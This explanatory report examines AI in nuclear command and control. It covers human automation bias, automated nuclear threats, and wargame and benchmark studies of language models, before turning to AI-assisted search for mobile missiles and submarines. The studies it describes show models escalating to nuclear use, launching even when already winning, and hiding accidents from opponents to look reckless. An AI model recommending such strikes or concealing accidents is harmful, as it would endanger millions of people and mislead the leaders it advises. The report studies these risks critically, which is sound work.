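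Horowitz and Kahn tested how ordinary people use AI advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten increasingly difficult rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

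People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. People who did badly in practice rounds also changed their answers more often. But the researchers counted every change, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it led them to a wrong answer.

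In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked separately at rounds in which the AI was wrong and a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of these rounds, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

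The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 percent, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

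The two groups appeared to reject correct advice at nearly the same rate, in about 44 and 45 percent of the rounds counted. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because the count seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (for the cadets, 516 compared with an expected 524). The study is therefore weaker evidence about how often people reject correct advice than about how often they accept wrong advice.

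The results apply best to junior officers in a warning center, whose work includes sorting signals into threats and non-threats. Heads of state have a very different task and cannot verify an alarm by comparing it with a picture, which might make them rely on the software more. They also have advisers and know that a mistake could kill millions, and some research suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. No experiment has tested these pressures on a real head of state.

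Participants in both experiments also knew whether each recommendation came from an algorithm or a human. A president may not know this about a report that has passed through several offices, so his staff's automation bias can affect his decision even if he distrusts AI.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

Automation could also influence a leader through an opponent's threats. A government might let a computer launch its nuclear weapons if an enemy crosses a certain line, creating the kind of uncontrolled danger that Schelling described. The government's leader could no longer back down at the last moment without first switching the system off.

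In three experiments in the United Kingdom, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this would work. Each used a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon but keeps the launch decision for himself. In the third, an AI system will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controls.

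| | 800 adults (2023) | About 1,060 adults (2024) | 117 members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

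The second experiment used milder wording. In the first, the researchers told people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have made the automated threat sound more certain.

The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the explicit threat was automated, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

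The members of Parliament are probably the closest to a head of state of all the people in these studies. But only 117 took part, and they answered a survey without intelligence briefings or advisers. The experiment also assumed that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and an opponent that doubted it would have less reason to give way. The country making the threat would also risk a false alarm from its own sensors starting a nuclear war.

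The advantage of an automated threat therefore looks small, at least against politicians. A government might still be tempted to make one if it is losing a confrontation and thinks its ordinary threats no longer work. In the first experiment, explicit nuclear threats also led the British public to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to pay for defense, so a government that won the confrontation might later face a better-armed opponent.

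### The case for using AI

Most supporters of AI in nuclear command want it to inform leaders, not replace them. It might be most useful before any launch. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor nuclear sites continuously and notice unusual movements of vehicles, equipment or personnel. A few days of warning would help a leader far more than three extra minutes after a launch, because the leader would have time to ask the other government what it was doing. But such signs are often ambiguous, and an opponent can fake or hide many of them.

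AI might also prevent false alarms by combining information that different people hold. In 1995, software that matched launch notices with radar tracks could have shown the Russian radar crew that they were looking at Norway's research rocket. This job does not need machine learning, and neither did the error checks that American engineers added after the false alarms of 1980. The case for machine learning is stronger when a warning depends on faint patterns in more data than a crew can examine.

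A related argument is that software could steady people who are panicking. The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their combat system. A program could show a frightened leader the evidence that an attack is under way next to the evidence that it isn't, including which sensors had detected nothing. But the Vincennes case also shows that this helps only if people have a reason to believe the program when it contradicts them.

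AI could help a command system keep working after an attack. McDonnell and colleagues describe software that would replace damaged satellite links with civilian or allied ones, and tools that would let a small staff aboard an aircraft do the work of a larger headquarters. Leaders who trusted these arrangements would be under less pressure to launch before the first warheads landed. Software that passed on orders faster could also give them more time to decide. McDonnell and colleagues present these as opportunities and do not measure how well they would work.

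### When the gains would outweigh the risks

Better software does not necessarily make a whole warning system safer, because people may check the software less carefully. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Suppose a warning center has ten false alarms a year and its officers fail to catch one in 1,000. On average, 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 false alarms a year reach the leader, or one every 100 years. New software cuts the number of false alarms to two a year, but the officers now expect it to be right and fail to catch one in 100. The leader then receives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 false alarms a year, or one every 50 years, which is twice as many as before. The software would reduce the number that reach the leader only if the officers' failure rate rose less than fivefold.

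A military can measure that rate. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software. The tests should include correct warnings that look implausible, since officers who learned only to doubt the machine might dismiss a real attack. The center's staff would also need to practice working without AI, so that they could still judge the original data if the software failed or someone tampered with it.

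Decision-support software gives a leader longer to decide only if the time it saves goes to him. A military could check this by running exercises with and without the software and recording when the president hears of an attack and when he has to decide. If both moments come earlier by the same amount with the software, he has no more time to decide than before.

Saltini and Pan propose a numerical limit for the whole system, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. The more favorable result in the event-tree example, one in a million, would exceed that limit. No government could confirm such a low risk by observation, because it would have to run the system for millions of years. It would instead have to estimate the chance of failure at each step and multiply those chances together, and the estimates would be weakest for rare events, human behavior and deliberate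 deception. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find they cannot calculate the risk with any confidence. If so, governments would have a much better case for using AI to maintain equipment or watch for unusual activity in peacetime than for letting it assess an attack while a president waits to decide.

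## Whether AI systems take mutual destruction into account

Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike only if the people and programs advising a leader take into account the damage retaliation would cause. An ordinary planning program does this if a programmer has included that damage in the calculation. A large language model has no single line of code that shows whether it does the same, so researchers place models in simulated crises and record what they choose.

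### An adviser that leaves out retaliation

Suppose a program advises a government by comparing the expected losses from two options. If the government strikes first, the enemy's surviving weapons will do damage of 60. If it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy will strike first and do damage of 100. The expected loss is 60 from striking and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from waiting, so the program recommends waiting.

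If the programmer leaves out retaliation, the program counts a loss of 0 for striking and still counts a loss of 20 for waiting. It now recommends striking, although the crisis has not changed. It would recommend this for any chance of attack above zero.

Counting retaliation does not always favor waiting. If the chance of an enemy attack rises to 70 percent, waiting costs 70 and striking still costs 60. Let q be the chance of an enemy attack, A the damage that attack would do, and R the damage from retaliation. Striking has the lower expected loss when:

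q > R/A

Here the threshold is 60/100, or 60 percent. Striking first can be the better choice because it destroys enough enemy weapons to cut the damage from 100 to 60. Under mutual assured destruction, a first strike would not reduce the damage at all, so R would also be 100 and the threshold would be 100 percent. Striking first would then be worse than waiting unless the enemy was certain to attack.

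| Retaliation damage the program counts | Cost of striking | Cost of waiting (20% chance of attack) | Cost of waiting (70% chance of attack) | When it recommends striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 70 | At any chance above zero |
| 15 | 15 | 20 | 70 | Above 15% |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 70 | Above 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 70 | Never, short of certainty |

An AI adviser can underestimate retaliation, perhaps because it assumes that a first strike will find nearly every missile. It can also overestimate the chance of attack.

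The recommendation also depends on the government's goal. Suppose the government is certain to lose a disputed territory, which the program values at 50, unless it strikes. At a 20 percent chance of attack, the expected loss from waiting is now 20 + 50 = 70. The program recommends striking even though it counts retaliation in full.

All these calculations leave out the people the government would kill. The nuclear taboo, the norm that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable whatever the military value, is a separate reason not to strike, and it would apply even if the enemy could not retaliate.

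### How models behave in a long crisis

In an early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models play eight nations at once, choosing from 27 kinds of action over two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases to nuclear attack. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced the models from that time several times.

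Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models in longer simulated crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. (This is Kenneth Payne of King's College London, not the critic of McNamara's arithmetic.) Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

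In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

The actions formed an escalation ladder, a ranked list of steps from protest to all-out nuclear war. Payne's ladder had 30 steps and also included concessions, down to complete surrender. He gave each step a number for scoring but showed the models only written descriptions. The side that took the higher step usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

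The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because they could include sides that never fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every step numbered 450 or above, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats to attack the enemy's homeland. In one game Claude chose step 850 because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

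Published accounts disagree about what happened in 95 percent of the games, because two different results both come to 20 games out of 21:

- At least one side engaged in nuclear signaling in all 21 games.
- Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 20 games, or 95 percent.
- At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 20 games, also 95 percent.
- At least one side reached the level of strategic threats in 76 percent, or 16 games.

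The confusion over the 95 percent figure begins with King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), which refers to signaling in its headline but later quotes Payne on tactical use. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side signaled. At least one side signaled in every game, and 95 percent is the share with tactical use. The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond signaling.

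### Deadlines, accidents and concessions

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory would win. In 11 of these, one side won outright by gaining a large enough lead, often well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. The median of its highest steps rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning).

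In one game, two states competed for mineral deposits, all of which would go to the side with more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use "could invite retaliation, but the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won the game with a tactical nuclear strike. This resembles the example in which losing a territory makes waiting worse by 50, since GPT-5.2 gave more weight to the certain loss than to possible retaliation.

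The deadline may not explain the whole change, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the model was told that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime and the execution or imprisonment of its leaders. Either story might have led to escalation even without a deadline. To separate the two effects, Payne would have had to run the same story with and without a deadline.

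Accidents also affected the results. Whenever a model chose nuclear signaling or anything higher, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident was told about it. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation. Once it chose a final warning, one step below all-out war. The other time it chose a series of tactical strikes, three steps below, which it had described as limited to military targets in the disputed area. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

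Payne told the models about their own accidents and prompted them to consider signaling that an accident had happened, but none ever told its opponent. Some wrote that an accident might help them by making them look reckless. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance depend on both sides understanding that events may get out of control, but opponents in these games generally treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

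The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most conciliatory option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. They chose this 45 times, in about 7 percent of their decisions.

Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The second explanation fits the instructions he gave them. In the alliance scenario, for instance, he warned them that backing down would lead partners to defect to the rival. That warning could explain why no model surrendered, but it explains less well why none made even a symbolic concession in more than 650 decisions.

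Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent chose a lower step only 25 percent of the time. For actions at or above the tactical threshold, Payne gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Judging how much the nuclear actions mattered would also require knowing how often opponents backed down after conventional attacks.

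### Whether those models counted retaliation

The models in Payne's games often wrote about retaliation. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that further escalation risked catastrophe because the two nuclear forces were roughly equal. It then chose a series of nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked. This example shows that a model can mention mutual destruction without giving it enough weight to change a decision.

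The rules, however, gave mutual destruction little weight. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. If only one side did, it could win. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count the loss of a country's own cities. The models could not see the ladder's numbers, but they could see territory change hands, and a trailing side could recover by escalating.

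The story about an imminent attack went further by telling the models that the chance of attack was high and that striking first would limit the damage. On those assumptions, the complete sum in the earlier example also favors striking. Gemini accepted the warning and chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. In the same story, Claude wrote that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on a false one could itself start a war. It opened by pulling its forces back, though it later escalated and won.

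Claude's first response is what one would want from an adviser after an uncertain warning. But the game cannot show how any of these models would treat mutual destruction if the rules made it the likely result of an attack.

### How models answer a single question

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested more models on shorter tasks. The researchers, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, or stopping another state from acquiring them. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American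 and Chinese models answered each prompt five times.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear force most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

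Jensen and colleagues think the low rate of nuclear use is consistent with a nuclear taboo. It could also come from fear of retaliation, and multiple-choice answers do not show which consideration mattered. Jensen and colleagues also worry that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal.

These results look very different from Payne's, partly because of what the two studies count. Payne counts a game if either side crosses the threshold on any turn, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 16 turns, the chance of at least one use would be:

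1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

A low rate of nuclear use per decision can therefore produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games. For 95 percent of games to include it, the rate would have to be about 9 percent, so the models in Payne's games were still considerably more likely to use nuclear weapons than those in the benchmark. His games put rival models under growing pressure over many turns, while the benchmark consists of one question about one moment.

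The models' answers were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time, with rates from 25 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Variation between a model's answers would matter if several offices consulted the same model. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five. If three offices each ask once, the chance that at least one receives that recommendation is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. An office that receives it may not know that asking again would probably have produced a different answer. How much people rely on such advice depends partly on their automation bias.

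Consistent answers are not necessarily safe ones. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear force most often.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. Across all models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different policies and some openly threaten early nuclear use. Some models seem to have taken policy into account. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

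The difference could still affect a crisis if an American office used such a model to predict what North Korea would do. Forecasts that often included nuclear threats might raise the office's estimate of the chance of attack. In the earlier example, a rise from 20 to 70 percent was enough to reverse the recommendation even with retaliation fully counted. The benchmark did not ask models for forecasts, so it cannot show whether their predictions would show the same difference.

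Added pressure had a smaller effect. Some prompts also stated that the country's survival was at stake and suggested a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

A model's behavior in a crisis also does little to predict its answers to other nuclear questions. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in about 70 percent of their answers. But when a country was deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with these figures, so they can rank the models against each other but not against experts.

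### How models choose when retaliation is impossible

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing the example without retaliation. A model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons that is competing with Beta, a country without them. The model decides only the last of ten rounds. The instructions say that Alpha's leaders expect to win, that a nuclear launch eliminates Beta and wins the game, and that "There is no retaliation." They do not mention civilians or ethics.

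Touchent tested nine models in situations where Alpha was losing, level or winning, with 30 runs per situation in each of four languages. When Alpha was winning, it would have won without a launch. The table shows how often each model launched in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
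| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

Five models launched in most or nearly all runs even when Alpha was already winning. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 wrote that Beta could not retaliate and that the game modeled no downside to launching, so a launch removed all remaining uncertainty. The planning program follows the same reasoning when its programmer leaves out retaliation.

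The other four models showed some restraint that fear of retaliation cannot explain, which is better evidence of something like a taboo. But this restraint was often weak. In the English runs, Claude Opus never launched when Alpha was winning, but launched 90 percent of the time when Alpha was losing.

The Claude models and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese than in English in several situations. When the score was level, for example, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93 percent in English to 17 percent in Japanese. Its Japanese answers often mentioned civilian deaths or a moral duty not to launch, although the instructions mentioned neither.

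Touchent then explicitly told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the situation in which Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93 percent when the model reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 percent. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. But merely telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, so small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of language.

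One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. Japanese has many everyday words for people and objects, such as pianos and streetcars, that survived the atomic bombings. However, only one of the 8,646 written explanations in the study named Hiroshima, so if this history affected the models, they almost never mentioned it.

Prompting in another language would not be a reliable safeguard. Prompting in French reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent. Touchent used a Claude model to translate the prompts, which might have affected the results. However, translation would not explain the change when only the reasoning language differed.

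Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model might treat a country in a board game as a playing piece. Touchent also never ran the same crisis with an enemy that could retaliate, so the experiment does not show how much the possibility of retaliation would restrain the models.

### Whether instructions can reduce escalation

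In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control much of this escalatory behavior with simple changes. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

Their first change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Their second was to add an instruction of fewer than 50 words. The average escalation score fell as follows:

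| Version | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a hostile response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model took no nuclear actions when given the last instruction. Without it, nations averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or roughly one for every 12 nations.

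The instruction to consider hostile responses comes closest to making a model account for retaliation, but it helped less than asking for de-escalation. Telling a model to think about de-escalation may change how it ranks outcomes without improving its estimate of what the enemy would do.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. They tested one small model in one peaceful starting situation, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved anything besides less escalation, so a model could score well by conceding everything. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents exploited this and won. A good adviser would have to distinguish threats that a government can safely ignore from those it must answer.

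A lower temperature also makes answers more alike without making them more correct. It would probably reduce the disagreement that Jensen and colleagues found, since they ran every model at a temperature of 1. But if the most likely answer is bad, the model will give it more often.

### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear policy and wargames, think the main cause is the text models learn from. Most published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats, resolve and coercion, and much less is about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn mostly from the threats.

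The effect of language in Touchent's study gives this explanation some support, since models learn each language from different text. The Rivera study also gives it some support, because the model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

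Training text alone does not explain why models presumably trained on much of the same strategic literature behave so differently. That explanation also fits poorly with the benchmark, in which every model almost always avoided nuclear use.

Payne puts more weight on the models themselves. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond signaling in 40 turns. He suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods. Panda and Reddie describe him as suggesting nearly the opposite, that this training causes escalation.

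League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the game's goals may cause AI models to escalate. They ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

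League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which is very weak evidence. If none of a version's three runs led to nuclear use, the true rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Their game also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that they do not know which difference mattered.

GPT-5.2 helps in comparing the three explanations, because it appeared in three of the larger studies.

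| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis against another model | Crossed the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Long crisis, with defeat final at a set turn | Crossed it in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | Nuclear force in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last round, instruction to win, no retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on situation and language |

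These rates are not directly comparable, since some count whole games and others single answers. Still, the same model's rates range from almost never to almost always. Its training text and later training were presumably the same throughout, so they cannot explain the change unless the situation in which the researchers placed the model also matters. This supports League and Dawson's view that the game matters a great deal.

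The game cannot be the whole explanation either. In Touchent's study, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 had the same goal and rules when Alpha was winning, but the launch rate in English was 0 percent for Claude Opus and 100 percent for GPT-5.2. Most plausibly, the goal determines how much a model stands to lose by holding back, and its training influences how much loss it will accept before it recommends a nuclear strike. The evidence for an effect of training text is less direct, because none of these researchers could retrain the model on different text.

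A developer can change the balance with each new version. Payne expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they used. Touchent adds that a company may update a model without changing its name. Even if an earlier version did well, a military would therefore have to test the version it plans to use, with the instructions and documents its staff would give it.

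League and Dawson propose running one fixed model through one crisis a few hundred times. Half the runs would give the model a goal and half would let it set its own. Within each half, some runs would offer a menu of moves and others would not. Also varying whether the enemy can retaliate would create eight versions of the crisis. Running each version 50 times, for 400 runs in total, would show whether the model launches less often when the enemy can retaliate, and whether an instruction to win removes that difference.

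## AI that finds hidden forces, and automated systems that react to one another

AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if it never advises a leader. If one state's software can find another's hidden missiles, the second state may doubt that it could retaliate. If several states use software to watch for signs of attack, each may mistake the others' precautions for preparations to attack. Both problems grow with the number of rivals. SIPRI (2019) observed that regional rivalries and "strategic triangles" were gradually replacing the contest between Washington and Moscow as AI was advancing.

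### Finding a missile on a truck

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these launchers in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud.

Finding a mobile launcher takes several steps. Satellites photograph a region, and radar satellites cover it in darkness and through cloud. A classifier then picks out vehicles that look like launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train the classifier on. Another program checks whether a vehicle in one image matches a later radar image or an intercepted radio signal, and estimates where the vehicle could go next. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can digest.

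Militaries already use part of this process. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes that an American intelligence agency uses machine learning to do much of its initial sorting of satellite images. But no government has publicly shown that it can track every launcher through a war, which is much harder than sorting images.

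Speed matters because a launcher keeps moving. An attacker that has lost sight of one must bombard everywhere it could have gone. If the launcher travels at speed v, the warhead lands a time t after the last sighting, and each warhead destroys any launcher within a distance r, the number of warheads needed is roughly:

(vt/r)²

The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometers an hour and a destructive radius of 3 kilometers, both chosen for illustration.

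| Time from last sighting to explosion | Distance the launcher could travel | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (an hour of analysis, then a 30-minute flight) | 60 km | 400 |
| 30 minutes (instant analysis, then a 30-minute flight) | 20 km | 44 |
| 15 minutes (instant analysis, then a missile from a nearby submarine) | 10 km | 11 |

Faster analysis greatly reduces the area an attacker must strike, but even instant analysis leaves a large area unless the attacker can keep watching the launcher and redirect its weapons in flight. The attacker would need fewer warheads where there are few roads. The defender can easily raise the number, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the warheads needed to destroy it.

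### Finding nearly all of them at once

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to find almost every weapon at the same time. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A common cause, such as a failed satellite, could make the attacker miss many launchers at once.

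False detections are another problem. Suppose the same 100 launchers are on the road among a million ordinary trucks, and the classifier mislabels one truck in 1,000. It finds 99 launchers but also flags about 1,000 trucks. A second sensor could remove many of those errors, but the defender can build decoys to fool both. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy on the podcast, described other countermeasures from a paper by the analyst Thomas MacDonald, some as simple as hanging netting over roads. In a crisis, a state might also disable the satellites, though that would be a serious provocation.

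An attacker can test a classifier on old images, but it cannot try out a simultaneous strike on every launcher and submarine without starting a war. Lalwani asked whether a president would really believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

### Finding a submarine

Submarines in the ocean are much harder to find than trucks on roads or in forests. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater.

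Machine learning might combine faint signs from several sensors:

- Sonar on ships, submarines and the seabed picks up sounds that software can separate from whales, weather and merchant ships.
- Magnetic detectors register the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field.
- Radar satellites look for the slight wake a submerged submarine may leave on the surface.
- Underwater drones follow a submarine after another sensor has found it.

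Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the British defense think tank RUSI, argues in *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies have enough good sensors and mainly struggle to sort the data. Machine learning is well suited to that job. But Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that algorithms cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. A navy that makes its software more sensitive detects more submarines but also gets more false alarms. Despite better sonar and signal processing, the range at which passive sonar can detect a submarine seems to be shrinking. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied, which may be part of the reason.

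Cote (2019) points out that much depends on geography. American missile submarines can sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay in protected areas near home, called bastions, because they are easier to detect and sail from ports where American allies can watch the surrounding waters. In the bastions, attack submarines, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten any force that comes close to hunt them.

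China's submarines may be the least secure of the three fleets. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged its Type 094 missile submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. That assessment is old, but the newer, quieter designs described in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* are attack submarines. Stefanick also notes that the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022, so it has fewer available to hunt other countries' submarines.

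### Whether hiding is coming to an end

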